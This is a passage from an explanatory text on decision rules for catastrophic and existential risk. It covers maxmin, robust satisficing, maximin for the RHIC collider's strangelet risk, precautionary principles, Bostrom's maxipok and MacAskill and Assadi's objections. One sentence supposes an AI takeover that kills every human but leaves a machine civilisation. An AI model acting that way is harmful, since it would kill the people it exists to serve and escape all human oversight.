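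In the nuclear example, too, removing a tenth of an unknown risk narrows its range from 9 percentage points to 8.1, while a programme with an unknown effect turns a known risk of 5.5% into a range from 4.4% to 5.5%.

The climate figures are sensitive to the size of the loss, which Berger and colleagues call rather speculative. With risk aversion at 4, raising the aversion to disagreement from 0 to 10 cuts emissions by a further 1.3% if a collapse costs 10% of GDP, 8% if it costs 20%, and about 20% if it costs 30%. Few estimates exist of how averse people are to disagreement, and the model doesn't let the planner learn more before she acts.

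### Which probabilities are admissible?

The quality of maxmin's recommendations depends on the set of probabilities it is applied to. If the programme removes a tenth of the risk, its value under maxmin is a tenth of the highest risk in the set, so raising the upper limit from 10% to 20% doubles that value. If the set includes even one distribution on which a disarmament campaign provokes a war, the campaign's worst case may be a loss. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't settle which distributions belong in the set, because it derives the set from a person's preferences, not from the evidence.

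The smooth model is less sensitive to one extreme estimate, but it needs a weight for each distribution. Someone who can supply those weights can also use them to calculate an average probability, and an expected utility maximiser will ask why that person doesn't just act on the average.

Ambiguity aversion has the same problem with free information as REU. Suppose a maxmin chooser who values money linearly holds the bet on "black or yellow", worth $66.67 to her. Someone offers to tell her whether the ball is yellow and then let her switch to "red or yellow". If it is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, her bet wins only on black, and for all she knows there are no black balls. The other bet wins on red, which has a chance of at least one in three, so she will switch.

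She can foresee that listening amounts to exchanging her bet for "red or yellow", which is worth only $33.33 to her today, so she would pay up to $33.33 not to be told. This assumes that she updates every distribution in her set in the standard way. A resolute chooser would listen and keep her original bet, but after hearing "not yellow" she would be holding a bet she considers worthless in the worst case.

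### Good enough on most estimates

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that maxmin and alpha-maxmin give extreme distributions too much influence. Alpha-maxmin uses only two distributions, however many others differ from them. In the nuclear example, when both the risk and the programme's effect were unknown, the programme's gain under alpha-maxmin was 0.05%. The most optimistic distribution had a risk of 1%, so the rule left out the case where the risk was 10% and the programme removed a fifth of it, a gain of 2%.

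A rival rule, robust satisficing, comes from work on long-term policy by Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation. In the version that uses probabilities, an option is satisfactory under a probability distribution if its expected utility under that distribution is good enough. The rule is to choose the option that is satisfactory under the largest share of the admissible distributions.

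Suppose the risk of annihilation is between 1% and 10%, and the donor can either remove a tenth of it or provide a sure health benefit of 0.35%. Give every risk in the range equal weight:

| Expected value that counts as good enough | Prevention is satisfactory in | Health is satisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of a safe future | 51% of the range | 48% of the range |
| 98% of a safe future | 14% of the range | 15% of the range |

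Maxmin and the midpoint both favour prevention. Robust satisficing favours prevention at the lower standard and health at the higher one, so the choice of standard matters as much for robust satisficing as the choice of probabilities does for maxmin.

Mogensen and Thorstad defend the idea of "good enough" by comparing distributions to voters. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines taxes with subsidies, and 40% prefer taxes alone. If there are two versions of the combined policy and each voter must name one favourite, the 60% may split evenly between them, and taxes alone will win. This can't happen if people vote for every policy they find acceptable and most supporters of one version also accept the other. Similarly, counting the distributions under which an option is satisfactory avoids the vote splitting that can occur when a rule counts those under which it is best.

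A harder problem is what it means for an option to be satisfactory under "more" distributions than another. Counting them requires a weight for each part of the range, and these weights look like probabilities. In the nuclear example, equal weights imply an average risk of 5.5%, which is the kind of single estimate the rule is supposed to avoid. One possible answer, from Mogensen and Thorstad, is that the weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the distributions is correct. If the evidence is too poor to support any precise probability, no single distribution is correct, so the weights can't represent uncertainty about which one is.

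They are not sure this will persuade everyone, partly because Lempert and colleagues often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that correct probabilities exist. The answer also can't be used for the more common version of the rule, which counts possible futures instead of distributions, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

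## Switching on a particle collider: maximin and the precautionary principle

Maximin compares options only by their worst possible outcomes, so it needs no probabilities, unlike maxmin expected utility and robust satisficing, which both start from a set of them. Its recommendation seems clearest when one option might destroy the Earth and the other looks perfectly safe. Some people saw Brookhaven National Laboratory's 1999 decision about whether to switch on a particle collider this way.

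The laboratory, on Long Island, was about to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it might create a black hole. As Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm them but drew attention to a different danger, the strangelet. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but journalists began asking about it.

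Wilczek, Jaffe, Busza and a fourth physicist then wrote *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a safety report that considered three possible disasters. The first was a black hole, which they dismissed because gravity is far too weak in such collisions. The second was that empty space might not be in its most stable state, and that a violent enough collision could start a collapse into another state, spreading at the speed of light. The third was a strangelet, a lump of matter containing "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had consumed the planet.

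A strangelet disaster requires four things: strange matter must be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it must last long enough to do damage, the lumps must be negatively charged, and the collider must be able to make them. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these unlikely and concluded that theory alone ruled out the disaster.

### Evidence from the Moon and the stars

Fast nuclei from space, called cosmic rays, have been colliding with other matter for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ collisions like RHIC's have happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us, and none has made empty space collapse. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance that it would cause a collapse is below about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

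The argument is less secure for strangelets. The Moon has survived some 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei, but a strangelet made there might be moving so fast that it would break up before it stopped. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so they could produce a strangelet that is almost at rest.

*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae. Supernovae are too rare for this to happen often, which limits the chance of disaster to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ over RHIC's ten years. But Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that this argument also has a gap, because a short-lived strangelet could start growing on Earth but would decay before a star could form around it.

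The limits depend heavily on which natural collisions count as similar enough:

| Evidence | Upper limit on the chance of disaster in ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron hitting iron, at lower energies than RHIC's | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Stars: heavy nuclei meeting head-on at RHIC's energies | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Moon: very heavy nuclei hitting iron, at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
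| Moon: iron hitting iron, at RHIC's energies | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon: very heavy nuclei hitting iron, at RHIC's energies | No useful limit | – |

### Why one in 50 million may be too high

The last column multiplies each limit by a world population of six billion, as Kent (2003) does in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Dar and colleagues had called their limit of one in 50 million "safe and stringent". Kent replies that nobody would have allowed RHIC to run if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a risk-averse society should regard a one in 50 million chance of killing everyone as at least as bad. Under REU with R(x) = x^1.5, that chance is as bad as about 180 certain deaths.

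Dar and colleagues also wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, although their limit allows an average of one disaster over that time. In the first version of their report, Jaffe and colleagues said that limits as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", a claim they removed after Kent criticised it.

The head of the panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Each person's risk is tiny, about the same as an American's annual chance of dying in a shark attack. But judging the experiment only by each person's risk ignores the fact that everyone would die together.

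Kent guesses that most people would accept at most about ten certain deaths for the sake of RHIC. Ten deaths among six billion people correspond to a risk of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ of killing everyone, and only the first limit in the table is lower. Kent also roughly estimates that destroying the Earth would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives. If future lives count as much as present ones, the acceptable risk falls to about 10⁻¹⁶, and no limit in the table is low enough.

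None of this shows that RHIC is dangerous. The limits give the largest risk that the evidence does not rule out, and Kent accepts that the true risk is zero if current theory is correct. He objects to treating these limits as sufficient reassurance.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Relying on theory creates a different problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

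P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total risk is a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so making the report's figure smaller would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), but using that figure would still leave the total at about one in a million.

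A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The argument from supernovae has about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a total chance of about 0.3%. The cosmic-ray argument did have a gap. Observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. RHIC had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this and corrected for it, which gave a limit on the risk of 10⁻¹² per year.

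Ord and colleagues apply the formula to the LHC, supposing that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the second term (the chance that the safety argument is flawed times the chance of disaster if it is) must then be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think it would be overly bold to assume this without further argument.

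That last number is the weakest part of their case. It matters most to the result, but the formula can't supply it, and a flawed proof of safety doesn't make the machine dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues stress that the assumptions under which the cosmic-ray limits fail would not make strangelets any easier to produce. Suppose the safety argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that each of the four conditions for a strangelet disaster would then have a 1% chance of holding. If the conditions are independent, the second term is 10⁻¹¹, or 0.07 expected deaths. But if a single mistake about quarks would make all four hold together, it is 10⁻⁵, or 65,000 expected deaths.

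Additional arguments help if they don't share the same weaknesses. The LHC's defenders argued that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would keep their electric charge, and that any dangerous ones would already have destroyed certain dense stars. If each argument had an independent one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But the arguments are unlikely to be fully independent. In RHIC's case, Kent notes that the limits from cosmic rays rely on theoretical assumptions.

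### What maximin says about the collider

If RHIC runs, the worst possible outcome is the destruction of the Earth. If it doesn't, the worst outcome seems to be that physicists learn less. Maximin therefore forbids running it, and no evidence could change this without reducing the probability of disaster to exactly zero. The table shows how many certain deaths would be as bad as the risk under each rule:

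| Rule | Risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Risk of 10⁻⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 120 | 6 × 10⁻³¹ |
| REU, R(x) = x^1.5 | 180 | 9 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Maximin | 6 billion | 6 billion |

According to *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, either ambiguity aversion or risk avoidance can provide a basis for focusing on the worst case. Maximin takes both to the extreme. It is the limiting case of REU and also what maxmin expected utility becomes when every probability distribution is admissible.

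Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objects that no one could live by maximin. Suppose a New Yorker must choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that she would have to fly to. Because the plane could crash, maximin requires her to stay in New York, however safe the flight and however much better the job. It would also forbid her to cross a street or drive over a bridge. Harsanyi's underlying complaint is that maximin violates continuity. A decision should not depend entirely on whether the probability of disaster is tiny or zero.

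Rawls did not recommend maximin for everyday choices like this. In *A Theory of Justice* he gave three conditions that make it reasonable:

1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
2. She cares little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin would guarantee her.
3. The other options have possible outcomes that she could hardly accept.

The New Yorker fails the first two, since she knows roughly how safe flying is and cares a great deal about the better job.

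Harsanyi answers that maximin is sensible only when it leads to nearly the same choices as expected utility. The second and third conditions do make the choices similar. If a gamble could gain g or lose L, an expected utility maximiser refuses it when the chance of losing is above g / (g + L). When the possible loss is a million times the gain, she refuses at any chance above about one in a million. She doesn't need a precise probability, only some confidence that it is above that level. The two rules still lead to different choices when she is confident that the probability is far below it.

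In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a "core precautionary principle" on Rawls's conditions, adding a fourth condition that the outcomes considered must be realistic possibilities. The fourth condition excludes most of Harsanyi's everyday examples, but it makes RHIC a borderline case. The destruction of the Earth is clearly unacceptable, and the strangelet limits depend too much on their assumptions to count as reliable probabilities. It is debatable whether people care little about what the collider could discover, and whether strangelets are a realistic danger.

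The first and fourth conditions are also hard to combine. Calling a possibility unrealistic requires at least a rough judgment that it is very improbable, so the chooser can't be completely ignorant of the probabilities. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's project altogether, arguing that several precautionary practices from navigation fit our intuitions better than a single principle does, and that these practices can't be ranked from weak to strong.

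### Precaution against precautions

Precautionary principles differ greatly in what they require. A weak version holds only that a lack of proof does not justify ignoring a serious danger. A strong version prohibits or restricts any activity that might cause serious harm until there is good evidence that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Banning a drug may leave patients untreated, and banning nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Cancelling the collider experiment could also do harm, because, as Kent concedes, its results might contribute to some unforeseen discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of this is not necessarily small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. Anyone who cancels the experiment because of a remote danger therefore has to explain why they can disregard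 the remote chance that cancelling it would prevent such a discovery.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) still favours special precautions against catastrophes, for three reasons: people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and sometimes no one can assign probabilities. Only the third reason supports a rule other than expected value, since the first two are reasons to apply expected value properly. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein finds maximin appealing for potentially catastrophic climate risks whose probabilities are unknown. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* adds that serious problems arise if removing the worst case would impose high costs, sacrifice very large benefits or create uncertain risks of its own.

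Defenders of precaution can reply by requiring a minimum of plausibility. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a version of the principle that applies only if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" for the catastrophe. Ord and colleagues use a similar idea to explain why their argument doesn't forbid dropping a pencil. No known mechanism links a dropped pencil to the end of the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to cause a disaster than holding on to it, and the two remote risks cancel out. For strangelets, by contrast, physicists can describe step by step how one would consume the Earth. That meets the requirement if "plausible" means only that such a mechanism is conceivable, but not if every step must also be likely.

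Another reply is that precautions should be proportionate to the danger and should not sacrifice more than they protect. Brookhaven had options between cancelling RHIC and starting it on schedule. Kent suggests that more theoretical work, perhaps with preliminary experiments, could have considerably lowered the upper limits on the risk, and that people with no stake in an experiment should help to agree on an acceptable risk well in advance. Ord and colleagues propose having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real. A much smaller risk can justify a delay than a permanent ban, because a delay sacrifices much less.

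Some people involved in the collider decisions wanted to judge new risks by comparing them with natural ones. An asteroid large enough to threaten humanity with extinction hits the Earth perhaps once in a billion years, so on this view an experiment is acceptable if its annual risk is below 10⁻⁹. The upper bound on RHIC's risk derived from supernovae is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, twice that threshold, so it does not show that RHIC passes. Kent rejects the comparison because an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by saying that natural deaths are far more common.

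### When the worst can happen either way

The asteroid raises a more basic problem for maximin. Cancelling RHIC doesn't make humanity safe, because a war or an asteroid could still end it. Let extinction be worth 0, survival 100, and survival with RHIC's discoveries 101:

| | RHIC is harmless | RHIC is dangerous | War or an asteroid ends humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run RHIC | 101 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancel RHIC | 100 | 100 | 0 |

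Both options now have a worst outcome of 0, so maximin ranks them equally. It would still do so if the collider were 99% likely to destroy the Earth. A plausibility threshold doesn't help, because nuclear war and asteroid impacts are plausible by any standard. Rawls could answer that maximin doesn't apply here, since no option guarantees an acceptable minimum. But then it doesn't apply to most real decisions about extinction either.

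Rawls breaks ties between societies by comparing the second-worst-off person in each, then the third, and so on. Comparing the results in the table the same way favours cancelling RHIC, because the second-worst result is 100 if we cancel it and 0 if we run it. Now suppose we add a fourth column, in which RHIC's discoveries would save humanity from some other disaster. Running it is worth 101 in that column and cancelling it 0. Each option then has two zeros, and running RHIC wins because 101 is higher than 100. If we then split "RHIC is dangerous" into separate columns for strangelets and black holes, cancelling it wins again, even though the probabilities haven't changed.

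Maximin gives even stranger results if some futures are worse than extinction. In Pettigrew's model, the Happy Future Fund, the Quiet End Foundation and the status quo all leave a long miserable future possible, so maximin ranks them equally. The only way to rule out that future is to make extinction certain. Maximin would therefore rank a collider that was sure to destroy the Earth painlessly above one that was sure to be harmless.

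Maximin does forbid running RHIC if we apply it to the difference the decision makes. Cancelling the collider makes a difference of 0 whatever happens, while running it could make things worse by 100. But a donor who used maximin this way would also refuse to pay for asteroid defences, because in the worst case they achieve nothing and she has lost her money. If she applied maximin to the state of the world instead, she would see no benefit in the defences unless they removed every possibility of extinction.

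## Putting existential catastrophe first: Bostrom's maxipok rule

Maximin gives little guidance about extinction because almost no real option rules it out. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) proposed maxipok, a rule that uses probabilities instead. Under maxipok, people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK" outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe, such as extinction or a permanent global dictatorship.

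Suppose a government can pay for either a festival or an asteroid-tracking programme. In the worst case, humanity dies out either way, but the festival at least gives people a good last year, so under maximin the government should fund the festival. Bostrom jokes that under maximin we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow. Under maxipok, the government should fund the tracking programme because it makes survival more likely.

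The argument for the rule starts from the claim in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) that advanced technology could support a vast number of happy people across the reachable universe. Every year of delay in settling it would therefore waste an enormous number of possible lives. But if the settled future would last a billion years, a year's delay loses only about a billionth of it, while cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point gains a hundredth, as much as avoiding a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care most about the probability that settlement happens at all.

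Bostrom says maxipok is at best a rule of thumb and not "a principle of absolute validity", because people have other moral aims too. He intends it to help them set priorities. Donors are drawn to projects that feel rewarding, and preventing a disaster that has not yet hurt anyone offers little of that feeling.

### When there are only two outcomes

In one simple case, maxipok is exactly right for almost any attitude to risk. Suppose every future is worth either L or H, with H greater than L. Option A leads to H with probability p, and option B with a lower probability, q:

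| Level of value | Chance that A reaches it | Chance that B reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| L or below | 1 | 1 |
| Above L, up to H | p | q |
| Above H | 0 | 0 |

A is at least as likely as B to reach any given level, and more likely to reach the levels between L and H, so A stochastically dominates B. If p and q were equal, the two options would offer identical chances. Any rule that considers only amounts and their probabilities and respects stochastic dominance must therefore rank these options by their probability of H, the OK outcome.

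The proof covers expected value, expected utility with any utility function that rises with value, and REU with any risk function that rises with probability. People who follow these rules may disagree about how much to give up for a higher p, but not about which option is better.

It doesn't cover donors who are averse to risk in the difference they make, because they sometimes prefer dominated options. Suppose one project would save humanity in 3% of states and doom it in 1%, while another would save it in 1.5% and never do harm. The riskier project raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points and the safer one by 1.5, so maxipok favors the riskier one. A donor who applies R(x) = x² to the difference she makes values the riskier project at −0.019, which is worse than doing nothing, and the safer one at 0.0002.

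### When surviving futures differ

When there are more than two possible outcomes, it also matters how good the future is if we avoid catastrophe. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) approximates the expected value of the future as the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe multiplied by the average value of the future if we do. Suppose the chance is 80% and the average value is 0.5, where the best feasible future is worth 1. Raising the chance to 82% gains 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010. Raising the average value to 0.52 gains more, 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016, but maxipok still favors raising the chance.

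The gap can be much larger. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, considers an 80% chance of survival and an average value of only 0.1 for surviving futures. Removing the whole risk would then gain 0.02, while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 0.72. These figures measure how much there is to gain, not how much a donor could achieve. MacAskill says the strongest argument against working on the quality of the future is that progress is difficult, and he claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

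Aversion to risk about the world can restore the choice that maxipok recommends. If every surviving future is worth exactly 0.5, a chooser with R(x) = x² values the higher chance of survival at 0.0162 and the better future at 0.0128, so she chooses the higher chance of survival. Any power function with an exponent above about 1.6 leads to the same choice.

But she may change her mind if surviving futures vary. Suppose half of them are worth 0.2 and the other half 0.8, which leaves the average at 0.5:

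| Change | Gain in expected value | Gain in REU, R(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival from 80% to 82% | 0.010 | 0.0113 |
| Value of the mediocre futures from 0.20 to 0.24 | 0.016 | 0.0192 |
| Value of the good futures from 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.016 | 0.0064 |

She would rather prevent extinction than make good futures better, but she would rather improve mediocre futures than do either.

### A world government that prevents extinction

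Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a case where following maxipok would do harm. In this case, small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also permanently entrench more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

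MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an act into two parts. If P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, K is the average value of the future if we avoid one, and the subscripts x and b stand for the act and for doing nothing, then

change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

If the future without the government is worth 1, the first term is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the second is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. Forming the government therefore loses 0.04, although maxipok recommends it. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't change this result. With a power function, forming the government becomes the better option only at exponents above about 5.1, roughly twice what Buchak considers the limit of reasonable caution.

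In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) accepted that humanity's long-term potential matters most but denied that reducing existential risk must be the best way to protect it. Smaller lasting changes, which Beckstead calls trajectory changes, could matter as much. The framers of the United States Constitution, for example, could easily have written it differently, but it is now hard to change.

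In an e-mail that Beckstead published with the post, Bostrom replied that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, because they would trap humanity in a radically worse state. He also said that maxipok is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If they vary continuously, we need a more complicated calculation.

### Are futures all or nothing?

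MacAskill and Assadi call a strict version of this condition Dichotomy. It holds that the difference humanity and its successors make to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or close to some very high value, and that nothing we do can lead to a future in between.

Maxipok follows only if the differences in value within each group of futures are small compared with both the gap between the groups and the changes in probability that we can bring about. Suppose all good futures are worth between 0.95 and 1. The world government would then keep humanity among the good futures, but maxipok would still give the wrong answer, because the loss of 0.05 is larger than the one-percentage-point change in the risk of extinction.

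MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons for believing Dichotomy. One, which Bostrom suggested in the e-mail to Beckstead, is that any sufficiently good civilisation might eventually approach the best possible path. For instance, people may run out of selfish wants as they grow richer, and then spend most of their money on doing good even if they care about it only weakly. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid learning it. Rich people may also have selfish wants that never run out, such as being richer than everyone else, or may spend their wealth on mistaken ideals, such as building endless temples to a favoured god.

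A low upper limit on value could also support Dichotomy, since most surviving civilisations might come close to that limit. With the bounded function from Cowen's bet, 1 − e^(−N/K), the world government becomes the better choice if N would otherwise exceed about 2.8K.

Like Beckstead and Thomas, MacAskill and Assadi doubt that badness has any such limit. Suppose a happy society of a hundred billion people is close to the upper limit on goodness. Humanity could reach about 10²² star systems, and using all of them to create suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as that society is good. Even a one in 10²² chance of this would make humanity's survival bad on average, so a view that limits only goodness would support extinction rather than maxipok.

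Dichotomy might also hold if the best use of resources were thousands of times better than nearly all other likely uses, because a future that missed it would be almost worthless by comparison. Some experiences may be far better than others. Bertrand Russell wrote of giving up the rest of life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived light, sound and weight grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same.

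MacAskill and Assadi ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and ten neutral years otherwise. They think the guaranteed option is better, or at least not clearly worse, which suggests that the best possible experience is less than a thousand times as good as those moments. But risk aversion could explain the same choice. With R(x) = x^1.5, a person would refuse the gamble unless the prize were more than 31,000 times as good. Their other version of the choice avoids this problem by replacing the gamble with three certain days of the best possible experience. They remain undecided about whether the best uses of resources are so much better than the rest.

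Even if they are, different groups could divide the resources of space among themselves. The value of the future would then depend on how much each group controlled, and could fall anywhere between the extremes. In online discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that division among a vast number of groups would support Dichotomy, because good and bad territories would average out to about the same total in every future. This is a fair point if nobody can affect the average, but changing the values that most groups start with would affect it.

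MacAskill and Assadi add that anyone who is unsure whether Dichotomy is true should assign some probability to intermediate futures. They acknowledge that a theory that implies Dichotomy could still dominate the average if it also made the best futures far more valuable. But they doubt that we can compare value across theories in this way without giving excessive weight to whichever theory assigns the highest values.

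### Changes that last

Maxipok could still be justified without Dichotomy if only existential catastrophes had permanent effects. A dictatorship that made the world 5% worse for a thousand years would hardly matter if humanity then recovered and lasted a billion years. MacAskill and Assadi reply that if only extinction has permanent effects, we should maximise the chance that civilisation survives in some form, which is a different rule from maxipok. That rule would give no reason to prevent an AI takeover that killed every human but left a civilisation of machines.

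They also think that some values, institutions or distributions of power are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. They suggest two ways this could happen:

- People could give an advanced AI the task of enforcing a constitution. It could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check that its goals had not changed.
- Groups that settle other star systems might be able to hold them against much stronger attackers because of the enormous distances, so the original division of space could last indefinitely.

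Earlier events could matter by affecting these. A dictator whose power was at first secure for only ten years could use that time to secure it for another twenty, and then use AI to make it permanent.

MacAskill and Assadi conclude that people who care about the long term should work on "grand challenges", which they define as events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This work still includes preventing existential catastrophes, but also deciding the rights of digital beings and the rules for settling space. They don't estimate how much good a donor could do in these areas, so they show that maxipok can miss good options but not how often it does.

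### A principle or a rule of thumb

One commenter in the online discussion argued that maxipok, as a rule of thumb, can't be true or false, and that we should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might use. On this view, the world government example refutes only "strong maxipok", the claim that nearly everyone who wants to improve the world impartially should adopt the rule as a guiding principle.

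Bostrom's words support both readings. In the 2002 paper he calls maxipok only a rule of thumb, but in the same passage he says that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration, and *Astronomical Waste* calls it priority "number one, two, three and four". He also warned Beckstead that philosophers can always make a principle safer by weakening it, until it amounts to "do what is best" and is no use to anyone.

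As a rule of thumb, maxipok requires a much weaker assumption than Dichotomy. The commenter suggested that most permanent changes whose effects we can predict would either leave the future about as good as before or destroy more than 90% of its value. Changes of the second kind are existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would usually be right even though some futures fall in between.

Another commenter pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it far harder to agree on which values to make permanent. The expected values leave out this practical advantage of maxipok. But a reader of *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi's summary of their paper, objected that we often don't know how to reduce existential risk either. Slowing AI development might lower that risk, or might let less careful developers get ahead.

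### If some futures are worse than extinction

Maxipok treats every existential catastrophe alike, so it counts extinction and a billion years of misery as equally bad. In Pettigrew's model, it therefore recommends the Happy Future Fund, which a donor with R(x) = x^1.5 ranks last. The fund shifts a small amount of probability from extinction to misery, and maxipok gives no weight to that shift.

Suppose a good future is worth 1, extinction 0, and a miserable future −w. A project prevents extinction in a small fraction of cases, and some of the futures it saves turn out good and the rest miserable. The table gives the share that must be good before the project is worth supporting, if the miserable future starts with a probability of 2%:

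| Badness of the miserable future, w | Expected value | REU with R(x) = x², good future 80% likely | REU with R(x) = x², good future 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 83% |
| 4 | 80% | 83% | 95% |
| 10 | 91% | 92% | 98% |

MacAskill tentatively gives suffering 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness, because of uncertainty about morality rather than aversion to risk. When a good future is likely, weights like these matter more than the attitude to risk. A risk-averse chooser can still follow maxipok if she is confident that nearly all the futures she saves will be good. One commenter supported such confidence by arguing that large numbers of miserable lives are unlikely, since people could end lives that were worse than death, except perhaps where someone deliberately creates suffering as a threat. This argument assumes that the victims would be free to die, which a cruel enough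 regime could prevent.

If she lacks this confidence, she has to consider two probabilities, that of a good future and that of a miserable one. An option that makes good futures more likely without making miserable ones more likely stochastically dominates the alternative, so she can support it whatever her attitude to risk. *Beyond Maxipok*, an online essay, likewise proposes raising the chance of great futures and lowering the chance of "hellish" ones. Alongside preventing existential catastrophe, it proposes helping the world reach a state where it makes its largest decisions through careful reflection. The essay warns against committing to a particular design for that state yet, because a flawed one could become permanent. For now it recommends general improvements, such as more honesty and cooperation and better tools for finding the truth.

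## One disaster or many accidents: concentrated deaths and shared risks

Under maxipok, a disaster from which humanity would recover doesn't count, however many people it kills. Most safety policy deals with such disasters, and regulators have argued for decades about whether one accident that kills 100 people is worse than 100 accidents that each kill one. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as preferring the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same average, which is risk aversion applied to the number of deaths.

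Two people are enough to show what is at issue, in an example adapted from one that the economist Peter Diamond published in 1967. A government has to choose between three policies for Gus and Hana, and will then toss a coin:

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Gus's chance of dying | Hana's chance of dying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Both live | Both die | 50% | 50% |
| Lottery | Gus dies | Hana dies | 50% | 50% |
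| Named victim | Gus dies | Gus dies | 100% | 0% |

Each policy leads to one death on average, so a utilitarian is indifferent between them. Anyone who also cares about how the deaths are distributed will have a preference. Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, separates four such concerns with examples from food safety, where contamination may cause a mass outbreak, isolated deaths or deaths only among the elderly. For Gus and Hana, they give these rankings:

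| Aim | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Avoid catastrophe | Lottery and named victim tie, shared fate is worse |
| Equal outcomes | Shared fate is best, the other two tie |
| Equal prospects | Shared fate and lottery tie, named victim is worse |
| Less uncertainty for each person | Named victim is best, the other two tie |

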